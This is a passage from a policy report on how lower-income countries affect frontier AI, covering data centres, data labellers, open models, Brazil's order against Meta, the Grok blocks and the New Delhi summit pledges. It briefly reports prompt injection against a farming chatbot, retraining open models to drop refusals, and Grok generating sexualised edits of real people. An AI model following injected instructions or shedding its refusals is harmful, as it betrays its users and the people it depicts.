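Refusing tenants can also be expensive. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. By mid-November, banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned sites had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). After this scare over American rules, Malaysia has little reason to add strict rules of its own.

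### How ratings train a model

Developers usually turn human ratings into a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. If the prompt asks for something harmful, for example, the better answer may be a polite refusal. The reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

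P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that raters choose A is 73%. If raters actually choose A 90% of the time, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly.

This design limits the raters' bargaining power. Once the company has trained the reward model on their ratings, the model can score millions of answers without them. If raters in Nairobi went on strike, the company would get no new ratings but could keep using the old ones. Shutting down a data centre, by contrast, would stop any training run that depends on it.

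### Pay, unions and lawsuits

The best-known raters and labellers in a lower-income country worked in Kenya for Sama, a San Francisco company that OpenAI hired to help make its models less biased and less harmful. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that they earned less than $2 an hour. Abungu and colleagues also give an older figure of $13 to $16 a day, or about the same over an eight-hour day. Both figures are too old to show what Kenyan data workers earn today.

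Kenyan workers have organised and gone to court, mostly over content moderation, the job of checking social media posts for harmful material. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions, and other moderators later sued over mass dismissals. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases continue. The decision could matter to AI companies because they also hire Kenyan workers through contractors, though it didn't settle whether Meta had done anything wrong. In May 2023 more than 150 workers, including some who had worked on ChatGPT, voted in Nairobi to form a union. Sama had already announced that it would leave content moderation, which ended its moderators' jobs rather than improving them.

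Freelancers are harder to organise and to protect. *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) draws on eight months with 34 people in Bangladesh's online labour industry, 15 of whom labelled data. Some rented computers in internet cafés and learned the work from YouTube videos in languages they barely knew. Clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes threatened to sue them for taking credit. Some workers posed as Americans, using borrowed identities and software that hides a computer's location, and Bangladesh's government would find it hard to enforce a minimum wage on clients who believe these workers live in the United States.

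Higher pay would make a large difference to these workers but probably little to a frontier developer. Suppose a company buys a million ratings that take five minutes each, or about 83,000 hours of work:

83,000 hours × $2 = $166,000

83,000 hours × $20 = $1.66 million

A tenfold pay rise for data workers would add about $1.5 million, less than 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch. Abungu and colleagues concede that the largest companies may simply pay the higher wages.

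Making human feedback more expensive could also make AI less safe. Feedback is one of the main ways developers make models safer, and a company under pressure to cut costs might buy fewer ratings and release the model anyway. Abungu and colleagues assume instead that no company would want to release a badly misaligned model, so they hope higher costs will discourage companies from building highly capable AI. Better pay and psychological support are worthwhile for the workers' sake, but they are a poor way to slow AI development.

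### Do developers still need the raters?

Abungu and colleagues expected AI feedback to replace some human feedback. Anthropic was already using AI feedback to make its models less harmful and human feedback to make them more helpful. AI feedback has probably weakened raters' leverage since then. For mathematics and code, developers can use automatic checks instead of raters.

The remaining work may require more expertise. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher whom Abungu and colleagues cite, suggested in 2023 that more sophisticated rating was going to richer countries because it required more education. This would leave workers in Kenya and Bangladesh with the tasks easiest to automate.

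But specialists can live in lower-income countries too. OpenAI relied on Indian experts for IndQA, and people who can judge medical advice in a language such as Tswana are scarce enough to bargain over pay. So far, such specialists have influenced tests more than training. The large companies don't publish how many ratings they buy or where, so outsiders can't tell how far the balance has shifted.

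### Open models as a risk and a resource

Someone who downloads an open-weight model could train it to comply with harmful requests it was meant to refuse, or make it more capable in a dangerous field. Adapting a model takes little computing. The further training that produced AfriqueQwen-14B, the African-language model, took roughly 1/48,000 of the computing in California's threshold, so a rule about large training runs would not cover a job that size.

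The premise that strong models would remain open has held. In 2023 Meta was the main example. Alibaba and DeepSeek have since released strong open models too, and the Irish Times reports that developers outside China have widely adopted Alibaba's Qwen.

It is less clear that adapting a model makes it much more capable. Abungu and colleagues describe Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA model on ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 rated its quality at 92% of ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests of such models found that they had mainly copied the stronger model's confident style and had much less knowledge. A later model, Orca, narrowed the gap with larger and better training data. The starting model still matters a great deal, so a company in California or Hangzhou makes the most important decision, which is whether to release it.

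Abungu and colleagues propose that anyone who adapts the most advanced open models should send the government a risk assessment, with lighter requirements for small developers. Models as capable as the leading ones would need built-in monitoring, and the riskiest would need approval before release. These rules could work for a company like Sarvam, which has customers and a reputation to lose, but they would do little to stop someone who adapts a model in secret. Anyone who obtains the weights may also be able to remove the monitoring.

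Open weights also give local researchers access they would otherwise have to request. Sienka Dounia, an African researcher in AI alignment, told Brookings that companies had been sceptical of his requests. With an open-weight model, he could study its inner workings, retrain it and repeat a test years later. He could also publish his findings without the company's approval, whereas Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Kenya and its partners tested two open-weight models in ten languages.

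Researchers still need computers to use open models. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, in which 1% had a GPU on site and 4% paid for one online. The rest used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Most of those who paid could afford about $1,000 a month, which the survey equated to two hours a day on an Nvidia A100. That estimate now looks too low, because at the ₹134 an hour that a supplier bid in India in 2025, the same money would rent a newer H100 for about 20 hours a day. By 2023, researchers had also cut the memory needed to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, so the work could fit on a single GPU.

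Access to open models gives researchers independence but little bargaining power, because companies decide which models to release and can stop releasing them. Brookings suggests that African researchers could offer something companies lack, such as thorough testing in African languages, in return for access to closed models. That would work only if a company wanted the results badly enough.

### When a company can move the work

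Companies can easily move training between countries. After the US government acted in April 2025 to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance did more of their training in South-East Asia. A host country that imposed its own rules could lose the work in the same way.

Suppose a company leases chips in Johor for a three-month training run, and Malaysia introduces a safety inspection that would cost the company $20 million in delays. If the company can move the run to Thailand for $5 million, it will probably do so. Malaysia then loses the rent, and the model is no safer. But if Thailand and Indonesia adopt the same inspection, and moving to the next suitable site would cost $30 million, the company would save money by staying and accepting the inspection.

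Joint action therefore works only if it covers nearly all the places the company could cheaply move to. Members would also be tempted to cheat, since Thailand could attract the whole group's customers by quietly dropping the inspection. The group would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than the extra rent. The United States avoids much of this problem because it controls the supply of chips. Its November rule covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia without those countries having to agree on anything.

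A shortage of data centre sites would give host governments more leverage. Nusajaya took more than three years to go from cleared land to full operation, so a tenant that left now might struggle to find an equally large site. Governments have less power over a company that hasn't yet chosen where to build.

Governments have more power over sites that run models than over sites that train them. Google has a reason to keep servers in India because they give Indian users faster answers, while a company can train a model almost anywhere with chips and electricity. But by the time a model runs in Visakhapatnam, its developer has already made most of the decisions that Abungu and colleagues wanted governments to influence.

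Data work is even easier to move. If Kenya alone doubled the minimum wage for labelling, Sama could shift much of the English-language work to Uganda and India, where it has already employed workers. To prevent this, a wage agreement would have to include almost every country with cheap labour, English speakers and internet connections. An agreement on Kiswahili labelling might need only Kenya, Tanzania and a few of their neighbours, because companies can't send that work to countries where few people speak the language.

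A country can sometimes keep work at home without its neighbours' help if it controls something a company needs. Chinese companies can't take private data out of China, so they have to train there when they customise a model with a local client's data. Abungu and colleagues suggested that India might one day use its data in the same way. But a model customised for a Shanghai bank has to be trained on the bank's own records, whereas a frontier developer could decide to do without India's data.

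## Have laws in lower-income countries changed what AI companies do?

Laws in lower-income countries have changed what AI companies do, but mostly only inside the country that made the law. In 2024 Brazil's data regulator stopped Meta for two months from training AI on Brazilians' posts and won better terms for them. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's image tools became stricter for users everywhere within days, but governments of richer countries were also demanding that change.

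A country's laws could affect AI companies in four ways. A government can set binding rules that companies must meet before they sell in a large market. A court or regulator can stop a product that is already in use. Other countries can copy a law, so that it covers far more customers than those in the country that wrote it. And where enforcement is weak, companies and public agencies can deploy poorly tested systems, which might expose failures that developers would then have to fix.

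### Meta's training data in Brazil

From 26 June 2024, Meta's new privacy policy in Brazil allowed it to train its generative AI on people's public posts. On 2 July the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, ordered the company to stop.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains the reasoning of the Brazilian regulator, the ANPD. Brazilian law requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if the use respects people's rights and reasonable expectations. The ANPD objected that public posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and that the law does not accept legitimate interest as a basis for using such sensitive data. It also argued that people who had shared photos with family and friends, often years earlier, could not have expected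 them to be used to train an AI model.

Meta had also treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. It told users in the EU about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of it only from Meta's online privacy centre. They then had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, or about $9,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. A full year of fines would have cost Meta a little over $3 million. The company probably had more to lose from a long dispute with the regulator in a country where Facebook has 102 million active users.

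Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the regulator refused, because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or evidence. Cyprus Mail's *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil* (2024) reports that Meta then suspended those tools. The order had covered only the training, so Meta went further than the law required, and Brazilians temporarily lost access to the tools.

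The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta would notify people at least 30 days before using their data, disguise identities in the data, and make it easier to opt out, including for people who don't use its platforms. It could not use data from anyone under 18. The notices began on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

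This is strong evidence of influence, because the regulator gave a specific order and the company changed what the regulator had objected to. But European regulators had acted first. The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024) describes a campaign group's complaints to data protection authorities in eleven countries. On 14 June, 18 days before Brazil's order, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2024) announced that Meta had paused its AI plans for the EU. Britain's regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

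Meta's plan for the EU had also covered only adults' posts from the start. Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, therefore mostly won Brazilians protections Europeans already had. But Meta had not offered them to Brazilians, even after pausing its plan in Europe, so the ANPD deserves the credit for the change in Brazil.

The new terms applied only to Brazilian data, although a model trained on that data can serve people anywhere. It isn't clear whether Meta had used Brazilians' posts before the order, or what would happen to that data if it had. The ANPD left the main legal question, whether legitimate interest can ever justify this kind of training, to a longer inspection.

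### The blocks on Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or less. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, the first government to do so, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already sent X two notices and complained that the company was relying mainly on users to report abuse.

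On 9 January, a day before the Indonesian block, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also refuse to generate such pictures from scratch, but only in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia ended its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X told them about its safeguards.

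The ban on editing photographs was a global change to a leading company's product, and it came four days after the first block. But several other governments were also pressing X at the time. India's IT ministry demanded action on 2 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok on 8 January, and Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced his own investigation on the same day as X's new limits. Any of these could have prompted the change, and California and the EU can impose much larger penalties than a block in Malaysia. This case therefore does not meet the standard of attribution used for methods and tests.

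Brazil has since turned to the wider market for such tools. In a 2026 operational plan, the ANPD says it will contact app stores about apps that generate or alter intimate images of other people, under a decree that requires digital platforms to deal with criminal content. This could reach many small developers at once, including those with no office in Brazil.

### India's two-week permission rule

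On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as potentially unreliable. Shortly before, Google's Gemini had answered a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and a minister had said the answer broke Indian law.

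Taken literally, this was one of the strictest rules anywhere on releasing AI, since every language model is unreliable to some degree. Start-up founders and investors objected. A minister then said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, and lawyers questioned whether a ministry could create such a duty through an advisory. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required companies to get permission.

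The rule had little visible effect on companies in those two weeks. On 12 March Google said it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, which was about to hold a general election. But Google had announced similar limits for the American election in December 2023, so the advisory may at most have affected the timing. On 14 March the European Commission also asked Google, Meta and other large platforms how they were managing the risks generative AI posed to elections.

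### Which rules reach frontier developers?

Few lower-income countries have binding laws written for AI. The table compares five regimes, only one of which is a law in force.

| Regime | Status | Main duties | Does it reach frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's AI bill | Senate passed it in December 2024; still in the lower house in November 2026 | Assess risk before release, meet stricter rules for high-risk uses, pay rights holders | It would if it passed |
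| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Classify systems by risk, disclose AI-generated content, report serious incidents | Yes, if they operate in Vietnam |
| India's AI governance guidelines | Government issued them in November 2025 | None that are binding | Only if they choose to comply |
| African Union strategy | Member states endorsed it in July 2024 | None that are binding | No |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Government withdrew it in April 2026 | None | No |

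Vietnam's law applies to both foreign and local companies, and its heaviest duties fall on high-risk uses in areas such as health. A general chatbot would probably be in the middle tier, which covers systems that people might mistake for a human, and its developer's main duty would be disclosure. Most systems already in use have until at least March 2027 to comply, so it is too early to look for effects.

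Brazil's bill would matter more because the market is larger and the duties are heavier. According to Okolo and Raji, it would sort AI systems into excessive and high risk, require an assessment before a system reaches the market, and create a national body to enforce the rules. But it has stalled. In June the president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, said the text was unfinished and progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

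TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a Chamber committee approved a narrower bill on consumers' rights, including human review of automated decisions, deletion of personal data and audits for discrimination.

Brazil has had its greatest success so far with a data protection law that doesn't mention frontier models. India's AI guidelines are voluntary, but it also has laws that can bind AI companies. In February 2026 it amended its internet rules to make platforms label AI-generated media and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. A count of AI laws therefore leaves out some of what these governments can do. The count may also exaggerate their power, since a regulator needs staff and political support to enforce a law against a company the size of Meta.

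### Do lower-income countries copy Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford's term "Brussels Effect" covers both companies applying a European rule worldwide and other governments copying it into their own law.

The first kind depends on the size of the market and on how easily a company can split its product. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year in a country that requires a safety measure. The measure would cost the company $5 million a year if applied only in that country and $50 million if applied everywhere. The company will adopt it only in that country. If it could not split the product, it would have to spend the full $50 million and would do better to leave. It would then change the product for everyone only if it earned more than $50 million a year in that country.

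X blocked Grok from generating certain pictures in certain countries, which shows how easily a company can vary some products by country. Rules about training look harder to confine to one country, since no company would want to pre-train a separate frontier model for each, although Meta could comply with Brazil's order by leaving out some Brazilian data. A rule requiring a particular safety test before release would be more likely to have a global effect, but companies might respond by releasing the model late in that country, or not at all.

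There is plenty of evidence that other countries model their laws on the EU's. Okolo and Raji report that countries around the world have accepted the EU's data protection law as a model, and Brazil's law resembles it. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Chile (a high-income country) have all drafted AI bills that sort systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The Chilean bill's four risk levels are almost the same as the AI Act's. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations' voluntary AI guide also sorts systems by risk.

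Governments have also used models other than Europe's. The South-East Asian guide has seven principles that resemble those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Latin American governments adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration. UNESCO has 194 members, most of them lower-income countries, so the Latin American governments were copying a text they had helped to approve.

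Critics of the Brussels Effect argue that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement. A rule that depends on a well-staffed regulator achieves little without one. Copying European rules can still make sense for a small country, because companies already know how to comply with them and have less reason to leave its market.

Some countries have departed from the European model. The African Union groups AI's risks by the harm they could do to African societies: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to pollution from foreign companies' mines in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. A Kenyan bill from 2023 would set up a professional society and require licences for AI and robotics. Brazil's AI bill would make developers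 pay rights holders, whereas EU law lets rights holders opt out of data mining but doesn't guarantee payment. India's demand for advance permission also had no European counterpart.

Nearly all of these are drafts, voluntary texts or rules that a government has abandoned. One exception is the requirement in Brazil's data protection law that any use of a child's data be in the child's best interests. The Future of Privacy Forum says few data protection laws state this explicitly. The ANPD relied on the requirement when it objected to Meta's use of minors' posts, and the ban on using those posts outlasted the rest of the order. There is still little sign of richer countries copying any of these ideas.

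### What happens when nobody checks

A country with weak enforcement could influence AI by accident if systems failed there first and developers learned from it, but someone would have to find the failures. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over ten years. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The paper found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

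Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carried out many of the evaluations they describe. They report four recurring faults, and all four appear in one national model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country to help social workers decide whom to visit.

The model predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates them from their family, but the officials who use it understand its score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. Children whose cases never reach the authorities therefore tend to look safe. The developers tried five possible targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best.

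The model's advertised performance was also misleading. It scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was separated above a randomly chosen child who wasn't. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and the system flags the 5% with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, 300 would be separated and the system would flag 5,000. It catches 73% of the 300:

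0.73 × 300 = 219

219 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 4.4%

So the model misses 81 of the 300 children, and about 22 of every 23 it flags would not have been separated. This may be acceptable for a list of families to visit, but a social worker who had heard "94%" would probably expect far fewer errors.

The model also scored groups missing from its training data, such as 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents. Finally, the developers left out whether a child was Indigenous, but this didn't remove the bias. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risks than others.

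These findings are detailed and plausible, but readers can't check them, because the institutions that commissioned the audit in 2019 never released it. The four patterns rest mainly on this one case. Eticas did publish its audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. That audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's alarms were right 68% of the time for men and 39% for women.

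None of this concerns a frontier model directly. The child-welfare model and Robot Laura were each built for one purpose, so their faults give OpenAI or Google nothing to fix. Language models did appear in thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia by Eticas and GIZ, Germany's development agency. One examined a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and in Bihar, India. Its developers had checked its answers carefully but had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of the model. Model developers already know about this weakness, so the finding is more useful to the chatbot's owner than to the company behind the model.

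### Is money the missing piece?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the lack of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem", because people learn to audit when someone pays for audits. Every evaluation in their record happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN body chose to fund it, and small teams did the work on modest budgets. They want funders to require independent evaluation, pay for it from the system's own budget and guarantee publication in the contract. As a precedent, they cite medical journals, which in 2005 began to publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Registrations on the main American site tripled within two years.

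Eticas sells audits through its commercial arm, so it would gain from such a requirement. The proposal could still be right, but some of the paper's evidence points to other obstacles. The child-welfare audit had a funder, access to data and a finished report, but it held nobody to account because nobody published it. Amnesty International had money to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also call the capacity of the state "the binding constraint", because a landslide warning is useless if nobody can carry it to the village.

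Funders could pay for more auditors fairly quickly, but money alone can't make a ministry open its files or act on the auditors' findings. A legal requirement isn't enough either. After New York City ordered employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, fewer than 5% of those covered did so. A funder who withheld payments until a report was public would have more power than an auditor or a poorly enforced law.

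The same dependence on funders could spread to systems built on frontier models. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in lower-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that many services will come to rely on one company's model and on tests that the company designed, and that the services' future will be uncertain once the subsidy ends. If the partnership also paid for independent evaluation, it could produce the evidence from clinics and schools that developers lack.

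### How African governments write about safety

African governments could ask more of frontier developers, but most of their policies focus on other things. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten African countries and the African Union, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. Two researchers rated each document by hand for its tone and its emphasis on development and safety. They also rated how specific the strategies were about putting plans into practice.

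All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Emphasis on safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give comparatively little attention to safety, although they rate half of the strategies medium to high or better on it. Their conclusion is better supported for what they call structural risks, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power, or advanced AI escaping human control. The strategies mostly discuss disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's includes a formal way to assess risks, and Kenya's mentions the power of large platforms, but few discuss structural risks at length.

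Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' public statements scored low. Neither is a good guide to what officials do, because strategies may promise more than a government can deliver and public statements depend on the audience. The ratings are also the judgements of only two people, with no reported check on whether other readers would agree. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample represents the governments most active on AI.

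One explanation is that governments with urgent shortages of electricity, doctors and teachers reasonably treat AI safety as a later concern. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived. But those are the risks that the governments discuss most, so their arrival is not a reason to assign scarce staff to the structural ones. A stronger argument for acting now is that choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, so a country that waits may have to live with rules that others wrote. Even if a country acts early, its laws could do little about a misaligned model trained in California. Iluobe and Selvan accept this and want African governments to take part in international safety forums.

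## Has diplomacy by developing countries changed the rules for frontier AI?

Besides their claims about data centres, data workers and open models, Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that Global South countries could shape international rules for advanced AI because they had shaped other international rules before. Since then, these countries have changed what governments discuss about AI and some of what governments sign. No public evidence yet shows that their diplomacy has changed how any company builds or tests a frontier model.

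Shaping a summit's agenda, shaping its agreed text and changing what companies do are separate achievements. A country can get language testing onto the agenda and a sentence about it into the agreed text, and companies may still test as they did before.

### Climate and medicines

At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India argued that rich countries should cut emissions the most because they had caused most of the problem, and that poorer countries needed room to grow. India was the world's third-largest emitter and relied heavily on coal. The final agreement recognises "common but differentiated responsibilities". It calls on developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

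The other main example concerns drug patents. A 1994 trade agreement, TRIPS, required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. HIV was then spreading quickly in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere, and developing countries argued that public health should come before patents. In June 2001 African members and 17 other countries made that case at the WTO. That November, in Doha, all members declared that a government could license a company to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and could decide when to do so. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import the cheaper copies.

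In both cases, developing countries mostly won more freedom for themselves. Safety rules for frontier AI would have to restrain other countries' companies, which is harder to achieve. Abungu and colleagues briefly discuss a closer parallel. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries, used the review conferences of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to press for a fairer balance between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. It influenced the debate and the conference documents, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

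### What can they withhold?

Developing countries had something to withhold in both main examples. A climate agreement without India would not have covered its coal use. The WTO decides by consensus, so developing countries could have blocked the new round of trade talks that rich countries wanted to start in Doha. India and Brazil could also make the drugs themselves.

Developing countries have less to withhold in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have roughly 82% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of it even if no other country signed. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who concludes that the two countries building frontier AI have little need for anyone else's opinion.

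How much a developing country's signature matters depends on what the rule covers. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. A company could avoid the limit by training in a country that hadn't signed, such as Malaysia, where the Nusajaya campus is large enough. Malaysia's signature would then matter a great deal, though it matters little without such a limit. Developing countries could therefore help make a limit on training work, but they can't easily force the two powers to agree on one.

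Developing countries have more bargaining power over how companies sell and adapt AI products than over the rules for frontier AI, because companies want customers there. For example, these countries could press companies to test their products in local languages.

Abungu and colleagues also warn that the same diplomatic skill could make AI less safe. If governments see highly capable AI as essential for development, they may support looser international rules and relax their own protections for personal data and data workers. The paper recommends including these countries in the talks from the start, so that they don't distrust the result, and holding conferences to train their officials on the risks.

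### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, the first held in a developing country. On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies.

One pledge is to publish anonymised, aggregate information about how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, says the companies should do this by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. They can publish the statistics themselves or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*

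The other pledge is to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages, cultures and real uses, especially in the Global South.

Thirteen developers signed, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India.

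It is unclear who drafted the pledges. In the announcement reported in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw presents them as a joint effort by the companies and names no author. Bhatia and colleagues credit the pledge on languages to years of research and advocacy by language-technology experts, civil-society groups and academics. This is plausible, since the pledge addresses a problem those people had documented for years. But Bhatia and colleagues are themselves advocates on this issue, and without a drafting history, nobody outside the talks can tell whether researchers, Indian officials or the companies proposed the pledge.

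The companies also had commercial reasons to sign. India is the second-largest market for OpenAI's ChatGPT and for Anthropic, which announced this at the summit, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

The pledge on languages is also easy to keep. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that companies can choose their own tools and evaluation methods. The published summaries don't mention a minimum number of languages, a target score or a duty to release results. A company that translated 500 more English questions into Hindi, ran them once and never published the scores could reasonably say that it had strengthened its testing.

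Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consulted what has improved. They also want testing by outsiders the companies didn't choose, and legal protection for researchers who study models in good faith.

### What companies did before and after

Much of what the companies promised was already under way.

| | Before the pledges | Since the pledges |
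|---|---|---|
| Data on use | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had published aggregate figures | New figures due by the 2027 summit |
| Languages tested | OpenAI had an exam in 14 languages, and IndQA in 12 | No expansion publicly linked to the pledge |
| Results disclosed | Scores for some languages | No new disclosure publicly linked to the pledge |
| Changes to models | Developers were already adding languages | No change publicly linked to the pledge |

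Microsoft's figures appeared in its AI Diffusion Report. Two days before the announcement, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) cited the report's finding that people in the Global North use AI at about twice the rate of those in the Global South.

Microsoft's researchers had also been testing models in Indian languages for years. Before Samiksha, they had worked with Karya on Pariksha, which Microsoft says covered 29 models in ten Indian languages with 90,000 human evaluations. A month before the summit, the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* announced that the group would launch Samiksha there, along with benchmarks it had made with Anthropic. The pledge can't have caused these projects, though the summit may have given them a deadline and an audience.

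The clearest sign since February that the commitments are being taken up is the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on multilingual testing, which cites them. NVIDIA's extra Indian-language training for Nemotron 3.5 Super is still the clearest change to a model, but The Asia Group doesn't name NVIDIA among the signatories, and NVIDIA hasn't given the pledge as a reason for the training.

A fair test would compare the languages and scores in each signatory's last model report before February 2026 with those in its next few reports. A longer list of languages would be weak evidence, because these companies were already adding languages. It would be much stronger evidence if a company began to publish its models' failures in Odia or Hausa and cited the pledge.

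### From safety to impact

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain as meetings about the dangers of frontier AI. Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's declaration refers to "AI safety".

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Who endorsed the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
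| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

(Singh and colleagues give nine countries for Seoul but name ten. Early reports on New Delhi counted 88 or 89 signatories in total.)

Supporters see the wider membership as the main gain. The United States and Britain signed in New Delhi after refusing to in Paris, and China and Russia signed too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tino Cuéllar thinks the summit's attention to crop yields, public services and jobs was necessary for building a safety agenda that the rest of the world can join, and that it did not dilute the safety agenda.

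Critics object to what the summit left out. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by another consultancy, DGA Group, also finds that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up mostly at side events.

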